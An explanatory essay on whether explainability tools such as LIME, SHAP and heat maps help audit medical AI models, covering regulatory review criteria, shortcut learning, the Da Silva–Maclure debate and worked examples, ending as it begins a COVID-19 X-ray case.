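# Whether explainability tools still have a role in auditing AI models for safety and efficacy

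## What a safety and efficacy review asks, and what explainability tools produce

Explainable AI is a research field that tries to explain why AI models produce the outputs they do. It is needed because developers train most current models instead of writing their rules by hand. For example, the training procedure for a neural network that turns chest X-rays into risk scores adjusts millions of numbers until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. People can't make sense of the finished numbers by looking at them, so engineers call such a model opaque, or a black box.

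Anyone with suitable data can test an opaque model by comparing its outputs with the truth. Many regulators and philosophers hold that good enough test results justify selling an AI product even when nobody can explain how it works. Others defend a strong explainability requirement, a rule that bars the sale or use of any model whose decisions nobody can explain. An explainability tool too weak to justify such a rule might still help testers by catching a fault that the test results missed. Much of the evidence on this comes from medicine, because many medical devices must pass a formal review before anyone may sell them.

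### What the reviewer has to decide

A safety and efficacy review is an official or internal examination of whether a product does what it should without unacceptable harm. Under the U.S. Code (2010), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a medical device's safety and effectiveness for the people the maker intends it for and the conditions of use on its label, and weighs the probable benefit to health against the probable risk. In its guidance on uncertainty in these decisions, the FDA adds that a device should produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population. These criteria concern a device's results in a specified population and use, and do not include knowledge of how it works. Evidence that a model reliably finds pneumonia in adults who walk into an emergency department therefore does not show that it is safe or effective for newborns in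 intensive care.

Under the companion regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), reasonable assurance of safety has to rest on valid scientific evidence, which excludes isolated case reports, random experience and unsubstantiated opinions. The FDA may still consider such material when it is trying to identify a device whose safety or effectiveness is questionable. An explanation of why a model gave one patient a high score is much more like a case report than a trial. By analogy, it could hardly establish that the model is safe, but it could give a reviewer good reason to suspect that the model is unsafe.

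### The usual evidence

The easiest evidence to get is a held-out test. Developers set aside part of their data, train the model on the rest, and count its errors on the part they set aside. The held-out cases come from the same hospitals, scanners and years as the training cases, so they share every quirk of how the data was collected. A shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no stable link to the condition of interest, works just as well on the held-out cases. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) cites a data set in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome the model was supposed to predict. A model that relied on the ID would score very well in the held-out test, but the ID would not help it predict outcomes in a clinic that numbered patients differently.

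An external test uses data from places or times that were not included in the model's development. FDA's nonbinding draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives at least three geographically diverse US clinical sites as an example of what may be appropriate. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) tries to align national agencies' approaches. Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) separates external validation, which concerns the model, from clinical evaluation, which covers the whole device, its users and the surrounding workflow. A model can pass external validation but fail clinical evaluation, for instance because doctors misread its output.

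Reviewers also want results for subgroups, because an average can hide poor performance in one of them. Suppose a model catches 95% of cases in a group that makes up nine tenths of the patients, and 60% in the remaining tenth. If the disease is equally common in both groups, the model catches 91.5% of cases overall, and someone who sees only that figure won't know that it misses two in five cases in the smaller group. The FDA wants results broken down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinical site and equipment, including the brand of camera.

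Reviewers also consider evidence from use. In a silent-mode study, the model runs on real patients but clinicians cannot see its outputs, so the outputs cannot harm patients or bias the comparison. A reader study compares doctors who have the device with doctors who do not. For imaging tools that assist a doctor, the FDA typically treats this as the main evidence, because the doctor's final reading matters more than the model's. Prospective studies enrol patients and follow them in the setting where the device will operate. They cost more, but come closest to answering the question a patient would ask.

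A model's performance can decline after release even if the model stays the same, because the patients, the scanners or the clinic's habits change. Engineers call this drift. The FDA points out that users may be slow to notice it when the device is part of a highly automated process, or when the device makes a forecast and a different professional sees the patient's outcome. Makers can therefore keep monitoring the device, and IMDRF suggests that their logs include the inputs, the outputs and any heat maps or most influential features the device produces.

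None of these tests needs an explanation of the model, but all are limited because a reviewer can break results down only by variables that somebody recorded. Hospitals record age and sex, but not whether an image has a small printed mark in its corner. The FDA says a model may rely on features peculiar to the study data, or on a stand-in for a demographic group, and that this is particularly hard to identify in complex models because people may not be able to understand the variables involved. It concludes that the evaluation depends on the quality, diversity and quantity of the test data. This is sound advice, but it doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't know which kind of diversity is missing.

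The American rules are also unfinished. The FDA's draft dates from January 2025, and Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had made finishing it a top priority for fiscal 2027. In August, the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI, and how to evaluate those devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

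### Selling a model, auditing it, using it

In medicine, there are at least three decisions to inform, though people argue about explanations as if there were only one. Different people make these decisions, with different amounts of time.

Market access is legal permission to sell. In the United States, a maker can seek it by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market (the 510(k) route), by asking the FDA to classify a new type of device (De Novo), or by applying for full premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk devices. An AI device can count as equivalent to a device without AI if it has the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA may make a plan for monitoring performance once the device is on sale a condition of premarket approval, but it generally does not require one for a 510(k) submission.

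An audit is a structured examination of a model against stated claims or standards, before or after release. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) stresses that an audit guarantees nothing by itself, because somebody else has to act on the information it produces. Its worth depends on the auditor's independence and access. Diakopoulos prefers to call a product team's examination of its own work an evaluation. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. White-box access extends to the model's parameters, code and training procedure, and outside-the-box access extends to surrounding material such as the training data. The level of access determines which explainability tools an auditor can run, since some need only a large number of queries and others require the parameters.

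A reason to accept or override a model's output for a particular patient would help a clinician who has only a few minutes to decide. In March 2025 the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), gathered clinicians, academics, companies and officials to discuss what kinds of explanation different people need. According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which records the discussion and is not a policy statement, participants thought that explanations covering all of a model's predictions suit regulators, and explanations of single cases suit clinicians. They also warned that too much explanation can lower a clinician's confidence, while too little can lead to blind trust.

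How well a tool works for one of these uses is a poor guide to how well it works for the others. Heat maps that fail to improve doctors' decisions at the bedside might still be useful to an auditor with several weeks and ten thousand images. An auditor's success with a tool also doesn't justify giving it to every doctor.

### Kinds of explanation

Sources define "explainability" and "interpretability" differently. IMDRF, following the US standards institute NIST, uses "explainability" for an account of the mechanisms that underlie a system's operation and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output in context. Academics in the MHRA workshop came close to reversing these definitions, using "explainability" for why a model predicted an output and "interpretability" for how the model works. Like the academics, researchers who study the insides of neural networks use "interpretability" for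 methods that examine a model's internal computation and not only its inputs and outputs. Explainability tools are a wider category, covering any method that produces an account of why a model gives its outputs.

Some models are simple enough to understand without an explainability tool. A doctor can read a checklist that adds two points for age over 65 and three for low blood pressure, and work out any patient's score by hand. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." Other models need post-hoc explanation, which is computed after training for a model that wasn't built to be readable. This explanation is separate from the model and may not match it. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, and researchers measure it by planting faults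 and checking whether the tools find them.

Post-hoc tools fall into several overlapping families. Feature attribution scores how much each input feature, such as blood pressure, age or a word in a referral letter, contributed to an output. For images, the scores become a heat map (also called a saliency map), which lays colours over the picture. A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, fitted to imitate the complicated one and read in its place. Another family works with altered images. The auditor, often with the help of a second AI model, changes a picture until the output flips, and looks at what had to change. Unlike a heat map, this yields a statement about what the model would do with another input, which anyone can check by running the model. Interpretability methods start from the numbers that a network computes between input and output. Researchers look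 for patterns in those numbers that correspond to something a person can name, and may then alter the patterns to see whether the output changes accordingly.

The distinction that the MHRA's participants had in mind applies across these families. A local explanation accounts for one output, and a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour as a whole. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes an older view in which a model counted as interpretable if someone could briefly summarise its entire behaviour. That is not feasible for a large neural network, so newer methods summarise its behaviour around a single prediction. But a reviewer approves the whole model, and so needs a way to judge it from explanations of single predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues propose an algorithm that picks a small, varied set of cases for a person to inspect,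 while others average the attributions over thousands of patients. Both approaches can miss a feature that matters enormously for one patient in five hundred, because it may never appear in the selected cases and will nearly vanish in the average.

### LIME and heat maps

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near that input. It first cuts the input into pieces that a person can recognise, which are words for a text and patches of similar neighbouring pixels ("super-pixels") for an image. It then makes thousands of copies, each with a random selection of pieces deleted or greyed out, and runs the complex model on every copy, which requires only black-box access. Finally, it fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from the presence or absence of a handful of pieces, giving more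 weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and a large positive one means that the output tends to fall when that piece is removed.

LIME became well known through a demonstration outside medicine, in which Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages in a newsgroup about Christianity from messages in one about atheism. The classifier got 94% of the held-out messages right. For one message, LIME gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A held-out test could not have exposed this, because the held-out messages had the same kinds of headers. A test on messages from elsewhere could have shown that something was wrong, but probably not what it was.

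The same paper describes two limits. First, the pieces used in the explanation may not be able to express the model's reason. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", for example, no selection of patches can show why. Second, if the model is highly nonlinear even near the input, no linear formula will describe it faithfully. The copies are also random, so a second run can give a somewhat different answer. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations that users should not overlook.

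Most heat maps are made using white-box access. The simplest method colours each pixel by how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The software that trains the network can calculate this for every pixel in one pass. Other methods work backwards from the output, layer by layer, dividing the score among the pixels. One of these, DeepLIFT, measures each pixel's share against a reference input that the user picks to stand for an uninformative background, so two users with different references can get different maps of the same prediction. With only black-box access, an auditor can cover one patch of the image after another and record how far the score drops. All of these methods show only a location, and the person reading the map has to work out what the model is responding to there. A highlighted patch over the lower left lung could reflect dense tissue, a drainage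 tube, or the blur that a portable machine leaves behind.

### Shapley values, with an example

Dividing credit among features is difficult because features can affect a prediction jointly. In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to split a payout among players who earned it together. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) likens each feature to a player and the prediction to the payout. Lundberg and Lee built the feature attribution method SHAP on Shapley's rule, and it is now among the most common explainability tools.

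Suppose a hypothetical model reads chest scans using only two features, the density of the lung tissue and a small mark that one make of scanner prints in the corner of the picture. For one patient, the risk score is 0.10 with neither feature, 0.30 with lung density alone, 0.50 with the scanner mark alone, and 0.90 with both. Each feature's share of the rise from 0.10 to 0.90 depends on which is added first, so Shapley's rule averages each feature's contribution over every order.

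| Order | Lung density adds | Scanner mark adds |
|---|---|---|
| Density first, then mark | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Mark first, then density | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.50 |

In general, write v(S) for the score when the model has only the features in the set S. With n features altogether, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features it always equals one half, which gives

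φ(density) = ½ (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.30

φ(mark) = ½ (0.50 − 0.10) + ½ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50

The two contributions sum to 0.80, the difference between 0.10 and 0.90. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that an absent feature get a contribution of zero, and that a feature's contribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much as before in every combination. They prove that, among all methods that explain an output as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME with its usual settings does not, so its coefficients need not add up to the prediction.

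The proof covers how credit is divided and takes the four scores as given. In practice, somebody has to decide how to run a model "without" lung density, since most models cannot accept a missing value. SHAP averages the model's score over the values the missing feature might have had, so the 0.10 in the example is the model's average score when it has no information about the patient. To make the calculation manageable, the software often assumes that the features are independent of one another. If a hospital keeps the marked scanner in intensive care, where most lungs are dense, the software will then test the model on combinations that hardly ever occur, such as clear lungs and a mark, and its attributions will partly describe how the model behaves on them. The number of feature sets also grows quickly, and twenty features already make more than a million. *Robustness and Usefulness in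 AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact computation is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method stays fast as the number of features grows, so SHAP estimates the values from a sample.

An auditor would question the 0.50 that the mark in the corner adds to this patient's score. Dense lung tissue can be a sign of disease, but the mark comes from the scanner, and it contributes more to the score than the lungs do. At a hospital with another make of scanner, the same lungs would have scored 0.30. The auditor can now add images with this mark to the subgroups for testing, which nobody would have thought to do otherwise.

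These contributions describe one patient, and the model may ignore the mark in most others. If doctors send their sickest patients to that scanner, the mark may carry real information, and the model could be accurate at this hospital but inaccurate at hospitals that assign patients differently. Whether anyone is harmed also depends on the score at which doctors act. If they follow up every score above 0.25, this patient gets follow-up with or without the mark. If the threshold is 0.40, this patient gets follow-up only because of the mark, and so does a patient with clear lungs and a score of 0.50. The auditor also can't infer the model's behaviour from the contributions. A second model with scores of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 would yield the same contributions of 0.30 and 0.50, but removing the mark would leave this patient at 0.40 instead of 0.30. To settle these questions, the auditor has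 to blank out the mark in the whole test set, run the model again, and compare the error rates for each scanner.

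## The argument from a well-tested medical tool with a strange explanation

In the scanner mark example, a suspicious explanation gave the auditor a reason to run more tests. In 2023 the legal philosopher Michael Da Silva considered a case in which the tests come first. A medical tool passes every test that anyone could reasonably ask for, and then SHAP attributes its recommendations to inputs that make no obvious medical sense. Da Silva would leave the tool on sale and investigate. The example is part of a longer argument against strong explainability requirements. Its main target is a 2021 article by the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who wants such a requirement to be law.

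### Maclure's demand for reasons

Maclure starts from the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason. Because citizens of a free society disagree about religion and morality, those who hold power over them should justify its use with reasons that people of different convictions could accept. Maclure concludes that any organisation that automates decisions about people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities should be legally required to show that it can explain and justify them. Suppose a hospital's software moves a patient to the bottom of a waiting list and nobody can find out why. The patient can't judge whether the reason was acceptable or challenge it on appeal.

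A common objection is that human decisions are opaque too. Doctors often act on a hunch, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be the real ones. Maclure replies that we should consider institutions rather than individual minds. Courts and hospitals subject fallible people's decisions to hearings, reviews and appeals that bring reasons into the open. Maclure sees nothing comparable for opaque AI, because researchers cannot translate a segment of code into justifications in ordinary language.

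Others deny that humans and AI are equally opaque. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) points out that human decisions are easier to understand because people know a good deal about the social norms behind them. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* focuses on reasons that guide later conduct. A doctor who tells a colleague that age played no part in a decision has some incentive to ignore age the next time, whereas a low SHAP value for age creates no such incentive for a model.

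Maclure's position on how much explainability to require is not entirely clear. As Da Silva notes, Maclure says at one point that public reason does not require knowing how an algorithm works in a given case, and later that a human's confirmation of the output may be enough. But Maclure also criticises the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton for supporting medical AI that cannot explain its decisions, so Da Silva reads the article as defending at least a strong presumption in favour of explainability.

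### Da Silva's reply

Da Silva agrees that institutions are the right place to look, and argues that they support the opposite conclusion:

1. Public reason requires good reasons for a decision and an opportunity to challenge it. In health care, it has never required anyone to know how a treatment works.
2. Institutions already supply such reasons for drugs that nobody fully understands, and for doctors' judgment. Ethics boards, clinical trials, safety and efficacy reviews, cost assessments and professional guidelines all produce evidence that a doctor can cite.
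3. With some reforms, the same institutions can test opaque AI tools.
4. A strong explainability requirement would keep some of the most accurate tools from patients, and the available explanation methods are too unreliable to make up for the loss.
5. The law should therefore not impose such a requirement, at least on lower-risk tools.

Maclure therefore faces a dilemma. If public reason requires knowing how a tool works, it rules out much of medicine. If it requires only a justification for permitting the tool, good test results provide one, and Maclure has no disagreement with the defenders of opaque AI. In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) propose "institutional explanations" as a middle way between explaining every decision and relying on accuracy alone.

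The dilemma works well for market access, where the decision is whether to permit a product, but less well for the patient on the waiting list. Evidence that the software is right 95% of the time explains why the hospital uses it, but this patient may be one of the other 5%. Da Silva thinks that public criteria and a right of appeal are enough for such rationing decisions. However, a person can accept all the facts in a file and still dispute the weight that the software gave them. Buijsman argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) that accuracy figures are no help with that. Even Babic, Gerke and colleagues, who otherwise share Da Silva's doubts about explainability, make an exception for rationing. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), they imagine an AI system that decides which kidney patients get a limited number of dialysis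 machines. They would use a model designed to be understandable, even at some loss of accuracy.

Explainability tools also probably could not give Maclure what public reason demands. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues that on one common view, giving the reason for a decision means showing it in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective, which requires a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs. The outputs of explainability tools are better understood as causal explanations. When SHAP assigns 0.50 to a scanner mark, it identifies something that raised the score. This does not justify the decision to the patient, but an auditor wants to know about causes.

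Requiring explainability reduces accuracy more for some tasks than for others. Babic and colleagues expect the greatest losses for images and genetic sequences, which have very many inputs, and little or no loss for predictions from a few items in a medical record. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) cites a stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate machine learning methods and was as easy to read as an ordinary clinical score. Buijsman adds that empirical studies have not found a clear trade-off. A regulator would probably deprive patients of some benefit by rejecting an opaque model for chest X-rays, but might not by asking why a ten-variable risk score had to be opaque.

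### The comparison with drugs

Da Silva takes the comparison with drugs largely from the philosopher Alex John London, who made the best-known case for it in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, though how it works remains uncertain. London argues that in medicine, trial results are often more trustworthy than the theories that might explain them.

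The theories have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients, believing that this made the cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed they were wrong. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In one trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but had to stop early because the recipients developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group. Both practices had plausible explanations, and patients would have been better off if doctors had given them less weight. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless someone can show that it brings patients a compensating benefit.

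Cinà and colleagues think the comparison is selective. Hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because someone has to understand how the machine can fail. Doctors use lithium without understanding it, but that doesn't mean they should be content not to understand it. Cinà and colleagues also point out that AI can become unreliable when its input data changes, or can rely on correlations unrelated to the disease.

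This last difference seems the most important. Lithium is the same substance in every hospital, but an AI model's input depends on the local scanners, record systems and staff. A trial in five hospitals is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will perform in a sixth than of how a drug will, unless the five differ in ways that affect the model's performance. London's own proposals partly address this problem. They include approving a model only for the tasks on which researchers have tested it, testing it on data from varied settings, and rechecking its accuracy as clinics change.

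London also discusses a real case, a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. A team led by the computer scientist Rich Caruana found that it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than the general population. Hospitals typically sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. The team preferred a less accurate but readable model, in which they could correct the weight for asthma by hand. London objects that the network was right about who dies under current practice, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs intensive care, because nobody had tested it on that task.

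London concludes that people should test a model for exactly the use they intend. But the standard tests would not have revealed the problem with asthma. The asthma patients in the held-out data had received the same intensive care, so their low scores would have looked correct, even in a breakdown by asthma status. A trial in which the network decided who went to intensive care could have exposed the danger, but only by harming patients. Noticing the odd role of asthma exposed it without that harm.

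### False understanding, and who is at risk from it

Babic and colleagues also oppose an explainability requirement because post-hoc explanations can mislead. Such an explanation must differ from the model somewhere, or it would be the same model. A doctor who reads it may gain only what they call "ersatz understanding", a feeling of knowing how the model works without the knowledge. The explanation may also change drastically when a few pixels change, and it may misdirect investigators after an accident. Babic and colleagues are criticizing a rule that makes explanations a condition of marketing. They see no such problem when researchers use many rough approximations of a model to generate hypotheses and then test them, which is close to what an auditor does.

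Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam make a similar distinction in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021). In Cinà and colleagues' summary, they argue that explanations can help describe a model's general behaviour but not judge a single patient's result, because the user often cannot tell whether the individual explanation is sensible and falls back on intuition. If a heat map lights up over a kidney, the doctor sees a kidney and assumes that the model recognised one too. Cinà and colleagues accept this argument for images but think it applies less to health records, where an input such as blood glucose has a clear meaning and a doctor can consider whether it should matter for the patient.

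Ghassemi had already recommended using explanations to audit models and monitor them for flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on Ghassemi's 2020 seminar. In one experiment Ghassemi discussed there, people who could see a model's formula caught fewer of its obvious errors than people who saw only its outputs. In Ghassemi's own research, experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI, but the advice influenced their decisions as much as it influenced novices' decisions. Da Silva cites a study by Jacobs and colleagues suggesting that any explanation makes health workers more likely to follow a wrong recommendation.

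However, Buijsman reports that explanations reduced over-reliance in a few studies whose designers had tailored the explanations to make the AI's output easy to check. In a 2024 experiment by Nicolas Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with the help of a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped. Feature scores like SHAP's made little or no difference in most of the studies Buijsman reviews, and people who saw them were no better at predicting what the model would do next. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Christian Bjerring, 2026) argues that an explanation can help a doctor use a model well even if it does not reproduce the model's reasoning. That may be so, but experiments have yet to show this benefit for most feature scores.

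This kind of evidence has less bearing on audits, because the people in these experiments had to accept or reject one output at a time and usually could not check the explanation. An auditor can test the explanation, as with the scanner mark, and loses only a few days if the suspicion was wrong. A doctor who acts on a wrong explanation may give a patient the wrong treatment.

Auditors can still fool themselves. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that people misuse explainability tools and more readily believe explanations that confirm what they already think. The research they cite includes a study of data scientists, the sort of people who would carry out an audit. Reassuring explanations are probably more dangerous to auditors than odd ones. An odd explanation leads to a test, which can show that the explanation was wrong. But if a heat map highlights the lungs, as everyone hoped, an auditor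 may skip a test that would have exposed a fault.

### The tool that passes every test

Da Silva's argument is compatible with using explainability tools in an audit. SHAP and LIME can indicate which inputs probably drive a model's outputs. This helps auditors assess whether a tool did well in existing studies only because of overfitting, or learning quirks of the data it was developed on. The thought experiment is about how much a finding from these tools should count against a long record of success.

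In Da Silva's example, the tool has a very strong record. It meets high standards on diverse populations in diverse settings, and continues to meet them on new data that differ in important ways from the training data. Its developers have agreed to extra audits whenever its performance leaves a set range, and for a long time it never does. Patients would do better in the long run if doctors followed its recommendations than they did under the average doctor before the tool existed. SHAP then gives an odd account of which inputs matter.

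The strange explanation has several possible causes. SHAP may be wrong about the model, for instance because it ran the model on input combinations that rarely occur. The model may have found a real medical signal that nobody knew about. Or the model may be using a shortcut that happened to work at every site where anyone tested it. Da Silva would treat the result as a starting point for research, examine the data more closely, and audit the tool by other methods. Doctors should also tell patients about odd audit results when they ask for consent. But Da Silva sees little reason to withdraw the tool.

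A made-up example shows why the test record matters so much. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 candidate models are fragile, meaning that they rely on a shortcut that will fail somewhere in use, and the other 800 are sound. Varied external tests pass 5% of the fragile models and 90% of the sound ones. A held-out test, which cannot expose such a shortcut, passes 90% of both. Suppose also that SHAP gives an odd result for 60% of fragile models and 20% of sound ones, whatever tests they have passed. Then 10 fragile models and 720 sound ones pass the external tests, and 6 of the fragile models and 144 of the sound ones get an odd SHAP result. A model that passed the external tests and has an odd result therefore has a 6 in 150 chance of being fragile, or 4%. The same calculation for the held-out test gives 108 in 252, or about 43%.

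| Tests passed | Chance that the model is fragile, before SHAP | After an odd SHAP result | After an unremarkable SHAP result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied external tests | 1.4% | 4% | 0.7% |
| Held-out test only | 20% | 43% | 11% |

On these numbers, Da Silva is right about the well-tested tool, since 24 out of 25 such tools with an odd explanation are sound. If the tool had only passed a held-out test, the same SHAP result would mean it had close to an even chance of being sound.

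Whether a tool should stay on sale also depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that the tool is fragile, B the benefit if it is sound, and H the harm if it is fragile. Keeping it on sale does more good than harm on average if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × H, which means p must be below B / (B + H). If the harm is twice the benefit, the limit is 33%. The well-tested tool stays far below this limit after the odd result, but p for the weakly tested tool rises above it, from 20% to 43%. If the harm is fifty times the benefit, the limit is about 2%, and even the well-tested tool exceeds it after the odd result, when p rises from 1.4% to 4%. Da Silva restricts the conclusion to lower-risk tools and concedes that a single error may sometimes have severe consequences. For tools whose errors could be that severe, a reviewer could reasonably suspend sales because of an explanation alone until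 further tests settle the question.

If the strange explanation is found before the tool goes on sale, the tool has no long record of successful use, so the evidence for it is weaker than in Da Silva's case. Waiting also does less harm than withdrawing a tool already in use, which takes it away from patients who probably benefit from it. A few weeks' delay lets the developer remove the odd feature and repeat the tests. Investigating first therefore makes sense even if the tool will most likely turn out to be sound.

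Cinà and colleagues would use explanations even earlier, to discard clinically implausible models before anyone pays for a trial. They note that few drug trials succeed, and think researchers should be careful about starting many trials of tools whose workings are entirely unknown. London uses nearly the same fact to argue that plausibility is a poor guide, since about nine in ten drugs that enter development never reach the market, although most had a plausible theory behind them. In the made-up example, discarding every model with an odd explanation would remove 120 of the 200 fragile models, but also 160 of the 800 sound ones. It would be better to use the explanation to choose the next test than to reject the model.

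Some oddities are also more informative than others. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that used a very large number of variables to predict deaths in intensive care. A priest's visit turned out to be a strong predictor. Families call a priest when a patient is dying, so the model may be accurate wherever they do so. But if a hospital restricted visits during an epidemic, the model could begin to rate dying patients as safer than they are. The agreement in Da Silva's example would trigger an audit only after the tool's performance had dropped. Someone who knows that the model relies on priests' visits can warn hospitals in advance which change to watch for, without taking the tool off the market.

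### Certifying by understanding

In *Explainable AI*, the engineers Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) propose certifying AI systems on their explanations as well as their test results. They call this a move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", and compare it to inspecting the structure of a building. Certifiers would check explanations against conservation laws and other established knowledge. They would also observe how the explanations change under unusual conditions, which might reveal a failure before accuracy drops, and treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is unsure.

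The proposal is most convincing where explanations can be checked against well-established knowledge. If a model of airflow relies on something that violates the conservation of energy, an engineer knows that this is an error. London contrasted medicine with structural engineering because engineers know most of the relevant causes, whereas doctors often do not. An explanation that looks wrong to a doctor may therefore reflect a gap in medical knowledge. Medicine does have some settled knowledge, however. A reviewer does not need a complete theory of pneumonia to know that a scanner mark does not cause it. Vinuesa and colleagues themselves warn that explanations can be illusory, and want researchers to validate them before anyone relies on them.

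Cinà and colleagues call the choice between testing and explanation a false dichotomy, because thorough testing should happen anyway and the need for explanations depends on the use. Software that speeds up image reconstruction may not need them, but a tool that predicts complications might. Although they criticize the drug comparison, they do not think explanation methods are mature enough to become a hard legal requirement. They suggest letting developers choose a method and asking them to justify the choice. Da Silva's position is similar in practice, accepting SHAP and LIME in audits and calling for regulators to ask developers to justify their technical choices. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of 34 publications, found neither a consensus on whether explainability is necessary nor a trend over time.

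### Whether the strong review exists

Da Silva's argument depends on institutions testing AI tools well. Da Silva acknowledges the common criticism that reviews of drugs and devices accept weak evidence, and also that some AI tools escape review and consumer products may skip several of its stages. Da Silva replies that these faults affect all medical products, so governments should repair the system for all of them. With Colleen Flood and Mathew Herder, Da Silva has called for regular third-party audits after release and, at least for now, higher standards of evidence before tools that continue to learn in use are released.

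Buijsman raises a different problem, that testing a model alone doesn't show how well people make decisions with it. In one study, participants had to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. They got 53.9% right, slightly less than the 55.5% of a group without the AI, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those given an 85% accurate AI did worse than those given a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. Da Silva stipulates that patients would do better if doctors *followed* the tool's recommendations. A reviewer would also need to know how often doctors follow them, and whether they do so in the right cases.

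Buijsman grants that if an opaque tool improves its users' results, nobody can object to it because of its outcomes. Such cases may be rare when a person has to confirm or overrule the AI directly, so Buijsman recommends giving the AI a different role. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, an AI system replaced one of the two radiologists who normally read each image. The AI and the remaining radiologist worked independently, and patients had a further examination if either flagged their image. The screening found more cancers with less work. Nobody needed an explanation from the AI, because the diagnosis rested on the later examination. An auditor might still want one to find out which cancers the AI tends to miss.

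Few real products have been tested as thoroughly as Da Silva's imaginary tool. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that most AI devices on the American market had got there through the 510(k) route, usually without a clinical trial, and the public evidence for cleared devices is often thin. This doesn't justify the strong explainability requirement. In the made-up example, a model that has passed only a held-out test and then gets an unremarkable explanation still has an 11% chance of being fragile, so a rule that accepted explanations in place of tests would let many bad tools through. But an odd explanation should worry a reviewer much more when the tests are weak, as they often are now. The reforms that Da Silva wants will take years. In the meantime, a reviewer who has little test evidence can ask the developer for a SHAP analysis and for a second round of tests that leaves out any feature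 that looks out of place.

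## Chest X-ray models that detected COVID-19 by the wrong signs

In early 2020, laboratory tests for COVID-19 were scarce, so many research groups trained neural networks to find the disease on chest X-rays. They often reported accuracies well over 90%, better than earlier networks had achieved for ordinary pneumonia. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, at the University of Washington, suspected that the networks were recognising something other than the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), they checked this with an external test, heat maps and altered images. Because they used several methods on the same networks, we can see what each one added.

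### An earlier model that recognised the hospital

There was a precedent in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and kept images from Indiana for an external test. They measured its performance by the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

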